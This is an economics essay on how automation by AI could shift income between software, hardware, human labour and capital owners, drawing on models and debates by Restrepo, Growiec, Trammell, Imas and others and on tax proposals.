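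A rising average wage is a poor guide to later pay and doesn't show where the labour share is heading. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early model, wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, then may fall as fast as computer prices once computers do most jobs. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if a lack of computing power limits automation. If a lack of know-how limits it, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, and workers always lose pay when the last of their tasks is automated.

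### Does the income go to the software or the hardware?

Restrepo finds that almost all income goes to computing power, while Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that AI's share tends to zero in much the same economy.

Growiec and his co-authors divide production into physical action and instructions. Physical capital, which includes computers and robots as well as buildings and lorries, performs the action. The instructions are a cognitive input that people or AI software can supply. Hardware and instructions are gross complements, because a machine and its program can each do nothing without the other. People and AI may be complements or substitutes in supplying the instructions, depending on how capable AI becomes.

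If AI remains a tool that needs a person, people are the scarce part of the cognitive input and keep their share. The same is true in the long run if AI can do only some essential tasks alone. Once AI can do all of them, people are no longer needed for instructions, and a firm can copy software on to every machine it has, so machines become the bottleneck. If hardware starts with 40 per cent of income, the elasticity is 0.5 and the supply of instructions grows a hundredfold relative to hardware, the formula for the capital share gives hardware 98.5 per cent and leaves 1.5 per cent for software and people.

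One more copy of a program adds no output when every chip is already busy, so the copy earns nothing. Software in this economy is therefore essentially free, even though everyone needs it.

The prediction that software's share falls to zero depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the supply of instructions keeps growing faster than hardware, for instance because programs improve as well as spread. Elsewhere, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case software would keep a constant share. The second assumption is that pay roughly follows contribution. A company with the only capable model could limit access to it and charge far more than another copy adds to output, and they expect the AI industry to tend towards monopoly.

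The software share can also rise sharply before it falls. When capable AI first arrives, it can take over many machines that people used to operate, so for a while software is scarce relative to hardware. High profits at AI developers during that time would be weak evidence of who earns the income later. Korinek and Suh expect a similar pattern for specialised chips, which may earn very high returns until people have built enough of them and then become ordinary capital.

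"The AI share" can therefore be close to zero or close to 100 per cent in the same economy, depending on whether it covers only programs or also the machines they run. The AI production share covers both, so it does not change when income moves from a model's developer to the owner of the data centre. But the distinction matters a lot to anyone who wants to tax AI or own part of it. In this economic model, a tax on the use of AI models would eventually raise almost nothing, while a tax on hardware would cover nearly all income.

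### What the high-share result needs

None of these models predicts that machines will learn to do all essential work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses a fixed schedule of automation and notes that "the largest real-world uncertainty is an input, not a result." Automated production takes nearly all income only if the following conditions hold.

1. Machines can do the work that growth depends on, in consumer industries as well as in making more machines. They need not do everything. Thompson and colleagues show that it is enough if machines can do some set of tasks whose expansion alone lets output grow without limit. But robots that build robots are not enough. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which they do so unaided, while consumer goods still combine people and machines with an elasticity of exactly 1. Consumption then grows fast and the labour share never moves.

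2. Automation either finishes or stays ahead of the growth in machines. If it slows down with some essential tasks still undone, the extra machines make people scarcer and the labour share recovers.

3. The stock of machines grows far beyond the workforce. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this is assured, because the yearly gain in what a dollar of microprocessor can do fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. By the estimate they cite, progress in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models. Their doubt bears more on the date than on the destination.

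4. Land, energy and minerals do not become the bottleneck. If land takes a steady 5 per cent of income, Trammell and Korinek calculate, full automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 per cent, which still counts as nearly all. If land is a gross complement to everything else, its share eventually rises to 100 per cent and the machines end up as labour did. A scarce resource does not help workers in either case. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a tenth of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 even though the supply of human tasks never runs out.

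5. Markets pay each input roughly what it adds. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to change that. Taxes and transfers can then alter what people receive, whatever production pays them.

6. People do not go on spending a steady part of their growing incomes on things they value because a person provides them.

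## What could keep the share paid for human work high?

The share paid for human work could stay high if buyers still want people to do some kinds of work. In Restrepo's model, a plumber cannot charge more than the 40 dollars of computing that would replace her. A singer whose audience wants to hear a person faces no such limit, because no amount of computing can supply a human performance. Philip Trammell calls such a concert a human-intrinsic good, meaning a good or service that buyers value partly because a human provides it.

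Trammell sets out the case for and against in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He concludes that human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall of the labour share but not reverse it. Alex Imas, who debated him on Patel's podcast, thinks these goods will keep labour a substantial part of the economy. Despite this difference, they agree on other points, including that a mild preference for human work could in principle be enough to keep the labour share high.

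### How a mild preference could be enough

Trammell's example has two goods, one that machines produce (K) and one that people produce (L), such as live music. A consumer's utility, or level of satisfaction, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine goods can add at most 10 to utility, and human services at most 1. Nobody in this economy needs human services, and the first unit of human services is worth a tenth as much as the first unit of machine goods.

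Consumers adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to what one more unit of each good adds to utility, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying by the quantities gives the spending on each, so the labour share is

Le^(−L) / [Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)]

Suppose the supply of human services per person stays at 1, because there is never more than one worker per person, while the supply of machine goods grows many times over.

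| Machine goods per head (K) | Price of a machine good (human service = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

People like human services no more than before, but by the last row they have so many machine goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. The price of machine goods has fallen much faster than their quantity has grown. Machine goods still provide 94 per cent of everyone's utility, but people spend only about 1 per cent of their income on them, much as people in a rainy country pay little for water.

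Trammell points out that the same thing happens with any formula in which the benefit from machine goods has an upper limit. If the value of an extra unit of a good halves each time the quantity doubles, spending on that good stays constant relative to spending on labour. If the value falls by more than half, spending shifts towards labour.

Human services are also a luxury in this example. With 5 machine goods per head, a person with less than 38 per cent of the average income buys no human services. Someone with the average income spends 52 per cent of their budget on them, and this share approaches about five sixths as income rises further. So if everyone becomes richer, spending can shift towards human work even if prices do not change.

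These percentages are shares of what people consume, and the preference for human services doesn't apply to machines building other machines. In the earlier example, the economy earns 100 and reinvests 70. If its owners spent 52 per cent of the remaining 30 on human services, the labour share of all income would be about 16 per cent. Even if they spent all 30 that way, it would be only 30 per cent. A high labour share therefore requires both consumers who want services from people and owners who eventually stop reinvesting most of what they earn.

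### Why models with a single output miss this

The usual growth model has one good, "output", which people can either consume or turn into capital. One unit of output always makes one unit of consumer goods or one unit of capital, so the price of a machine in terms of consumer goods never changes. In this model, labour can keep its share only if people remain a bottleneck in producing both machines and consumer goods. That is implausible for machines, since hardly anyone cares whether a person assembled the robot that built a factory.

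A shortage of labour in machine production would also delay the effect in the table. The labour share rises in the table because machine goods become extremely plentiful, which happens sooner if machines can reproduce without human help. Trammell therefore suggests giving consumption and capital separate production functions, so that the price of a machine can collapse relative to that of a concert ticket. Capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades.

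Lumping all consumer goods together is also strictly valid only if people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are, which rules out luxuries by assumption. Many models that predict a labour share of zero therefore leave out the main thing that could prevent it, though they may still be right about the outcome.

### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the human element is part of the value. His opening example is Starbucks, which had the technology to automate much of its work and tried to run its shops with fewer people, but decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

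He thinks performers are the wrong group to focus on. In his debate with Trammell, transcribed by Patel, he gives the example of a doctor who fills out insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. Machines might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients would pay more to have a person do that, he would count the job as part of the relational sector, even though most of it is automated. He would include many teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers for the same reason.

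Imas expects spending to move towards human services as it once moved away from food. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and under 2 per cent are today, though Americans eat at least as much. He builds on a model from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri fitted it to household data from the United States and India and to postwar data for 39 countries. By Imas's account, rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of the shifts between sectors they observed, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. If that pattern continues, people would buy more human services because they are richer, even if those services were no harder to automate than other goods and services.

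Current household spending fits this story. The richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas adds that the more relational industries already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

However, none of this shows that buyers want a human. A rich family that pays for small classes may want individual attention for its children, which until recently only a teacher could provide. We can't tell from its present spending whether it would keep the teacher once a machine gives equally good attention. The 50 million jobs also include much work that people do only because machines can't do it yet.

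Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink, and says only that it will remain substantial. In Empiricrafting's interview *Alex Imas*, he went further and said that goods valued for their human origin "could be most of the economy" if automation is slow enough for people and firms to adjust.

### What people pay for a human

Imas and Graelin Mandel have tested whether buyers will pay more for something because a person made it. They asked people to bid real money for a physical art print. They told some bidders that a person had made it and others that AI had. They also told some that it was the only copy and others that there were 500. Each bidder saw only one version, so nobody could mark the AI print down by comparing it with the human one.

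Bidders valued a sole print by a person much more highly than a sole print by AI. According to Imas, being the only copy, rather than one of 500, raised the value of the human print by 44 per cent and that of the AI print by 21 per cent. He attributes the difference to buyers seeing anything AI has made as reproducible, however few copies exist.

On the podcast he said that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which doesn't quite match the 21 per cent gain in his essay. The gain may have been too small to distinguish from chance, but readers can't check because the essay gives neither the bids in dollars nor the number of bidders. In both accounts of the experiment, exclusivity matters more for human work.

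This helps Imas's case in one way, because human services such as lessons and massages are hard to copy, and each one is unique. But a designer whose work reaches a million customers would presumably lose part of the premium, even if every customer knew who designed it.

Earlier experiments suggest that people value exclusivity for its own sake. In *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2020) propose that people value an object more when others want it and can't have it. Imas says that willingness to pay in their experiments roughly doubled when buyers learned that a random group would be excluded. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Imas thinks the desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy because there is always somebody to outdo, and that the rich will keep spending because of it.

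They might not spend the money on people, though. When the Empiricrafting hosts asked him about a rich man who spends all day in a virtual world, Imas replied that a company could sell the man an item in the game that nobody else can have. That would keep the man spending, but the money would go to the company that owns the game. Exclusivity only helps workers if human work provides it better than a digital item or a private beach does. The print experiment gives some evidence that this is true for art.

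Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people will pay more for human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rate the same painting, song or headline lower when they believe a machine made it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans, but they didn't actually have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson used real incentives. They gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Readers rated the story lower when they were told AI had written it, but they were willing to pay just as much money and do just as much work to read the ending.

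The premium may also change as people get used to AI. Imas reports the common argument that people will come to see an AI therapist as simply the better product, but he considers the question open. Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes experiments in which people gave more credit to a human artist who had worked with AI if they had first considered art that AI made alone. An abundance of machine-made work could therefore make human work stand out. Because the premium depends on what buyers believe, it would need some protection against sellers who pass off machine work as human.

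### What else people might buy

Trammell accepts that people may always pay extra for a human to provide a service. But he doubts that most of the money they save on cheap machine-made goods would go to human services, since they could spend it on many other things.

Some things are scarce for reasons unrelated to labour, such as minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded flight paths and anything under patent. Neither these nor human performance dominates the economy now. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American output. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent of output. Imas would fairly object that these figures leave out nurses and teachers, but nobody knows how much of a nurse's wage is payment for being human.

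Contests are another possible use of the money. In an arms race, each country cares about its fraction of all the weapons. If every country doubles its stock, nobody is any safer, and each must buy twice as many weapons to gain the same advantage. Each weapon is then worth half as much as before, so military spending stays a constant share of total spending however plentiful weapons become. Trammell treats this as the natural middle case. Such spending would stop the labour share from rising to 100 per cent but would not push it to zero.

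The result depends on the kind of contest. If the country with the largest force is almost certain to win, each additional weapon is worth as much as the last, however many there are, and the military share can keep rising. Lawsuits may work the opposite way, because once both sides have excellent lawyers, the outcome depends on the evidence and further spending is useless. Hacking, marketing and the spread of religious or political ideas are also contests, and machines could do most of the work in all of them.

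A single use of machines that people never tire of can also make labour's share collapse. Suppose consumers in Trammell's example can put machine goods to one more use, which adds only 0.01 to utility per unit, however many units they already put to it. Trammell suggests philanthropy in which a donor who wants as much happiness as possible pays for ever more happy artificial minds. Longer life and research into new products are other candidates. Once people have about 7 units of machine goods for ordinary uses, they put all the rest to the new use. Labour's share is then 79 per cent with 10 units of machine goods per head, 27 per cent with 100 and 3.5 per cent with 1,000. The share can collapse even if only some people value the new use this way, especially if they are also the ones who save the most.

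### New goods

The ceiling of 10 in Trammell's formula assumes that machines keep making the same kinds of things. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 arguing that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians still spend almost nothing on singers. People instead invented new goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace.

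The race between invention and abundance is easy to put into numbers. In a slightly rescaled version of Trammell's formula, utility is

u = N(1 − e^(−10K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the most that machine goods can add to utility, and it is 10 in the original example. If machine goods double from 5 to 10 units per head while N stays at 10, the labour share rises from 52 to 99 per cent. If new products double N as well, the share falls from 52 to 35 per cent. N would have to rise by about three quarters to keep the share at 52 per cent. So invention has to keep up fairly well with the growth in machines to hold labour's share down, and occasional improvements aren't enough. Trammell expects invention to keep up, because advanced AI would do the inventing.

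His favourite analogy is soda. Americans drink far more of it than they did a century ago, and the Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of Coke to the most profitable amount. If the only alternative had been more and more 7Up, Coke would have taken a growing share of soda spending. But other companies kept inventing new drinks, and Coke's share of soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today.

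The Coke analogy is weaker than it looks, because Coke is one product and human work is a whole category. People also invent new human services, such as podcasting and boutique fitness classes, which few customers paid for in 1940. Imas accepts that labour's share goes to zero if the range of machine-made products grows fast enough and the range of human-made ones does not. Machines would have a strong advantage in creating new products if they did most of the research, but it isn't obvious that every new machine-made product takes spending away from human work.

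Imas thinks the decline of artisans shows little about what rich people want, because factory-made shirts replaced handwoven ones when most households were too poor to care who made them. He looks instead to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

Trammell replied in the comments below Imas's essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages. People have become hundreds of times richer since then, he wrote, but the share they spend on human performers is still about zero. The budget of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to the budget of an American with $40,000 today, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

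Trammell's argument seems stronger. Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's study of American household spending, which found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The country grew richer and machines became cheaper relative to consumer goods, so both forces in Trammell's example favoured labour. The labour share fell anyway, because new technology kept creating new uses for capital. Hubmer's evidence covers only recent decades, when machines could not do most of the work, and it concerns goods that need a lot of labour, whether or not buyers care who supplies it. But it shows that comparing rich and poor households at one moment can mislead about which way the labour share will move.

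### The cost of an hour

Human services also take up the customer's time, and nobody can buy more than 24 hours a day. Trammell notes that he would pay not to watch most films, including many he would somewhat enjoy, because he has better things to do. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening at the theatre, even if the ticket is free.

He illustrates this with another formula:

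u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time that she spends on a human service, and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a human is worth 1, and an hour with the machines is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once an hour with the machines is worth more than 1, she spends no time on human services. Their value to her has fallen to zero, so wages could fall to zero along with labour's share.

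People's appetite, physical stamina and room at home are also limited, so every meal by a human cook takes the place of one that might be healthier and taste better, and a handmade chair takes up space that could go to a more comfortable one.

The argument is strongest for entertainment, where each evening can go to only one thing. It is weaker for care, because a patient who needs an hour of physiotherapy will spend the hour whether a person or a robot provides it. Time therefore doesn't favour the robot unless it is faster, and its treatment must still be better by enough to make up for its not being a person. Trammell thinks machines will usually be that much better. He compares the choice to taking a driverless Waymo taxi instead of an Uber, and says that people who prefer the Waymo would not take the Uber even if it were free. But his formula goes to zero so abruptly because it treats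 every hour with a human as equally valuable. If the first hour a week with a good friend or therapist is worth far more than the tenth, people would keep the first and drop the tenth. Imas acknowledges that time puts some limit on demand for the relational sector.

### What happened to spending on computing

Computing is a partial test of what happens when a machine-made product becomes far more plentiful. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but the share of the economy that goes to computing has fallen, according to a result by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites. Moore's law is the observation that chips double in power every year or two. Trammell describes what he calls a pessimistic version, in which "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". People ran out of valuable uses for computing about as fast as engineers supplied more of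 it.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) quotes a similar account from Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, in which each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance that semiconductors stayed a modest share of output for decades. By 2018, few people would have wanted a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model, even though it cost three quarters less.

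This supports half of Trammell's example. A product can become enormously abundant without dominating spending, so even with trillions of future robots, spending on them would not necessarily exceed spending on people. Patel admitted on the podcast that he had been about to argue that it would. But much of the money people saved on computing must have gone to other things that machines help to make, rather than to singers or nurses.

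AI seems to have reversed the trend. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts that share at about 1.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 0.7 per cent from 2015 to 2022. The research group Epoch AI, which published her analysis, attributes to AI the cost of building data centres, networking equipment and whatever firms spend on computers above the earlier trend. (The result is lower than the 2 to 3 per cent estimated earlier from company reports, partly because it covers an earlier quarter and only investment inside the United States.)

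According to AI Directory's *Economists debate how much AI is boosting US GDP*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on computing for AI rose from 37 billion dollars in 2023 to 219 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the price of an answer from an AI system fell by 94 per cent. If that price fairly represents what the money bought, buyers spent six times as much and got about a hundred times as much. In Trammell's terms, each doubling of the quantity cut the value of another unit by much less than half. But a lot of this spending is investment by companies that expect customers to come later, so it reflects investors' beliefs about demand more than consumers' choices.

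Rents for AI chips have also gone up. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip has risen by 160 per cent since January 2026 and for the newer B200 by 120 per cent. The H100, which came out in 2022, is up by 35 per cent. The figures come from the data company Ornn via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so Patel takes the rising rents as a sign that people are finding more valuable uses for them. Imas agrees that new uses can push the value of computing back up.

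A shortage would also raise rents. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month before, apparently because companies could not get enough of the newer chips. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Because these measures differ so much, even the size of the increase is uncertain. Rents are also not the best number to watch, because computing's share of spending can rise while every chip gets cheaper, as long as the quantity grows faster than the price falls.

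### Which measurements would decide it

Imas says that economists lack the data to settle the dispute, and has called for a "Manhattan Project for data" on what consumers want. He would show people two versions of the same service, one that machines provide entirely and one in which a person does a single task, and measure how much more they would pay for the second. Studies so far mostly cover art and writing. Comparable results for medicine, schooling and elder care would matter far more, because people spend much more on them.

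But a single measurement of the premium would not be enough, because Trammell could accept a large premium today and still expect the labour share to vanish. Trammell and Imas disagree about how total spending on human services will change as people get richer and the machine versions improve. It would favour Imas if families with access to an excellent AI tutor hired more human tutors as their incomes grew, while it would favour Trammell if they kept saying they preferred a person but bought fewer hours each year.

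Economists would also need to track new products. Hubmer's study sorts spending into 362 fixed categories, so a new machine-made product within a category looks the same as an old product that now needs less labour. If Trammell is right, spending will keep moving to products that did not exist ten years earlier, and few of them will need human labour. Records of how people spend their time would similarly help test his argument about hours.

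Trammell and Imas could both turn out to be partly right. Trammell notes that the labour share might settle at a low but positive level, say under 5 per cent, or stay higher only because of a few star performers. In either case, his forecast of zero would be wrong, but most people's wages would still be a very small part of the economy. Imas has not said how small a share he would still call substantial.

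The closest thing to a new test is a modest auction experiment that Heinrich et al. (2026) registered in *Valuing AI Art* for June and July 2026. Some bidders will learn whether a person or AI made an artwork, or the poem on a mug. A similar auction for maths lessons or nursing care would be much more informative, but it would need a machine that teaches or nurses as well as a person does.

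## If people own the machines, which people receive the income?

People can receive all of an economy's income while earning almost none of it by working, because the income from machines and land goes to whoever owns them. In the earlier example, machines and land brought in 95 of an income of 100, and work brought in 5. Suppose 100 people live in that economy and all do the same amount of work. If they own equal shares of the machines and land, each receives 1. If one person owns all the machines and land, that person receives 95.05 and the others receive 0.05 each. The labour share is 5 per cent in both cases.

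Wages have so far spread income fairly widely. Growiec and colleagues point out that everyone has one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. As wages shrink relative to other income, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of property.

### How fortunes could grow without limit

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so their fortunes grow faster. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty's account is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

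In their view, he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been gross complements. When rich people built more factories, the return on factories fell and factory workers' wages rose. This limited the inequality that capital accumulation could cause, although inequality could still grow for other reasons.

Full automation removes the check because, if robots can operate other robots, one more robot stays useful however many there are. Its owner can keep reinvesting without driving the return down, so differences in saving compound. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and both earn 10 per cent a year on it, but one reinvests 90 per cent of the income and the other 50 per cent. Their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 per cent a year, so the first person is about 6.5 times as rich as the second after 50 years and 42 times as rich after a century. The second person's grandchildren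 could work their way back up in an economy that needs labour, but in a fully automated one, a family that spends its capital can't earn it back by working.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

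If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because poorer people tend to own assets that are of little use for making robots or generating power. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house in Kansas City is no use for either purpose, and the land under it isn't worth much, since the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

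Unequal access to investments makes this worse. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their founders, early employees and large investors can own them directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel think this is because more of a firm's value now lies in technology it keeps secret, which pension funds and very rich investors can pay experts to assess but small savers cannot. They concede that AI might reverse the trend by making firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. But they argue that wealth would grow more unequal even with equal access to investments, as long as rich families keep saving more than others for generations instead of spending the money or giving it away.

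If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would stop growing but remain high. One suggested figure for the Gini coefficient for income is perhaps 0.95, offered as an illustration, not an estimate. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

### Would capital keep accumulating?

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that easy substitution between capital and labour is not enough to push the labour share to zero. Unless machines replace people perfectly in everything, capital must also grow without limit. This requires the return on one more machine to always exceed the rate at which machines lose value plus the return that savers require for waiting. If the return on another machine falls below that total, people stop adding to the stock of machines, and labour keeps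 the share it has at that point.

The constant-elasticity formula given earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital starts with 40 per cent of income and the capital stock is worth three years of output. Capital then earns about 13 per cent a year (0.40 ÷ 3). As it accumulates, its return falls towards a floor of 5.3 per cent. If machines wear out at 5 per cent a year and savers want another 3 per cent, accumulation stops when the return reaches 8 per cent. By then the capital stock has grown ninefold and capital's share of income is 67 per cent. Workers receive the other third of a much larger income, and their wage is 1.8 times what it was.

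Albrecht thinks AI will raise the return that capital must earn, because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value every year, mostly because better hardware arrives, and savers want a 3 per cent return, capital must earn 33 per cent a year forever.

This part of the objection seems mistaken. Hardware becomes obsolete mainly because next year's model does the same work for less money, and that fall in price also makes it cheaper to add machines. Suppose a robot costs 100 dollars and an investor needs 33 dollars of rent in the first year, including 25 to cover the fall in the robot's price. If robot prices keep falling by 25 per cent a year, the rent needed on a new robot falls at the same rate, to below 8 dollars by the sixth year. Investors will therefore keep buying robots if another robot always adds at least 10 dollars of output a year. If prices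 stop falling, owners stop losing money to obsolescence.

Another robot might not always add 10 dollars. Albrecht notes that consumers may care very little about the trillionth chip and that land may run short. Either could keep the machines' share of income from reaching 100 percent.

Trammell and Patel have not answered Albrecht by name. On 9 January 2026, a day after his article came out, they added a note defining "full automation" as a state in which machines can make everything, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They therefore assume abundant capital, and they give no reason in the note to expect it. Still, if capital's share stopped at 67 per cent, most income would depend on ownership, but wages would keep people without property from falling ever further behind.

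### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive global tax on capital, which Piketty also proposed. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work.

Albrecht replies that as long as wages still matter, workers would pay for much of the tax. If savers refuse to invest for less than 3 per cent after tax, there will be fewer machines, and the return before tax will rise until savers get their 3 per cent. In the example above, suppose the government takes half of what capital earns after wear and tear. Savers then need 6 per cent before tax, so the hurdle, which also covers wear and tear, rises from 8 to 11 per cent. Capital doubles instead of growing ninefold, and the wage ends up about 35 per cent lower than without the tax. Even if workers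 received all the revenue, it would replace less than half of the wages they lost.

A global tax would not solve this problem, because savers can avoid it by saving less. Albrecht also sees a tension in the proposal. Trammell and Patel's argument that inequality will rise sharply depends on capital responding strongly to returns, but the more strongly it responds, the more of the tax falls on workers. The example assumes that savers will accept no return below 3 per cent. If they would accept 2 per cent, capital owners would bear part of the tax.

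The objection is much weaker once hardly anyone lives on wages. Someone with no capital then has no wage to lose and gains from any tax that pays for her income. But growth in such an economy comes from reinvestment, so the tax permanently slows it, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Suppose machines earn 20 per cent a year and their owners consume 3 per cent of their wealth. Capital then grows by 15 per cent a year if the government takes 10 per cent of the owners' income, and by 7 per cent if it takes 50 per cent. The higher tax raises five times as much at first, but after a little over 20 years the lower tax raises more each year. People without capital may therefore prefer a moderate tax to a very high one even if they care only about their own income. They would also want to postpone heavy taxes until wages no longer matter, but by then they may lack the political power to introduce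 them.

Owners can also move their capital abroad. They can't move an existing factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere, and full automation makes this shift of capital much quicker. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests all income in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about eight years. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes about seven months. Robots also don't need a skilled local workforce, so a tax haven could become a real industrial power and might even outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

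Some taxes avoid part of this damage. A flat tax on consumption does not discourage saving, because it takes the same share whenever the owner spends the money. But in the earlier example people consume only 30 out of an income of 100, so a 20 per cent consumption tax would raise 6, and owners who kept reinvesting could own a growing share of the economy. Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but natural resources earn at most about 5 per cent of income, so a land tax could not raise more than that until land became much scarcer. Trammell and Patel find taxes on large inheritances especially promising. About half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

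### When the owner lives abroad

A country may have no machine owners of its own to tax. Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* follows 2,000 simulated households as their economy automates, once with a domestic company owning the AI and once with a foreign one. In both cases the owner charges far more for its AI than it spends on computing, and the markup comes to about 13 per cent of the country's output every year.

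If the owner is foreign and the government does not tax the markup, the owner reinvests it in the country's firms and comes to hold about 69 per cent of the capital there. A tax on robots does little to prevent this, because competition keeps the profit on robots low. Taxes on AI revenue, or on licence fees as they leave the country, work better.

| Policy when a foreign company owns the AI | Revenue from AI and capital (% of output) | Foreign share of capital |
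|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, returned to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

If the owner is domestic, foreign ownership doesn't rise, but the Gini coefficient for household wealth is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. The lower figure doesn't mean residents are better off, because it leaves out the main beneficiary, who lives abroad. The government can tax a domestic owner's wealth, and in the simulation a 5 per cent wealth tax brings inequality back down to about the level under foreign ownership.

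The 69 per cent figure is high because, in the model, the foreign company can spend its earnings only on the host country's assets. If it bought the country's exports instead, income would still go abroad, but ownership would not have to. The size of the markup and the 30 per cent tax on licence fees are also assumptions, and the tax is higher than tax treaties usually allow. Wossnig considers the 13 per cent cautious because a company with an essential product might raise its prices further.

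Foreign ownership is an even bigger problem for poor countries. They have caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when machines no longer need workers, and each country's income would then be roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only some poor countries, and foreigners already own about half of South Africa's.

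### Why a token tax might stop working

Several Americans have proposed taxing the use of AI directly. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on every token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Growiec and colleagues think such taxes could at first reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI software than own machines. But software's share of income tends to zero in their model, so they expect the revenue to disappear. In the earlier example, where hardware ended up with 98.5 per cent of income, a 20 per cent tax on software would raise at most 0.3 per cent of income, while the same tax on hardware would raise 19.7 per cent.

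*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds the opposite: most of the lasting profit goes to the owner of the AI model, and a tax on robots misses it. The two papers make different assumptions about competition. Growiec and his co-authors assume that pay roughly follows what each input adds to output, while Wossnig assumes that the AI company keeps its pricing power forever. If rival models become about equally good, software should become cheap and governments should tax hardware. If one company stays ahead, a tax on AI revenue could keep raising money. Governments could tell which is happening by checking whether AI prices stay far above the cost of the computing.

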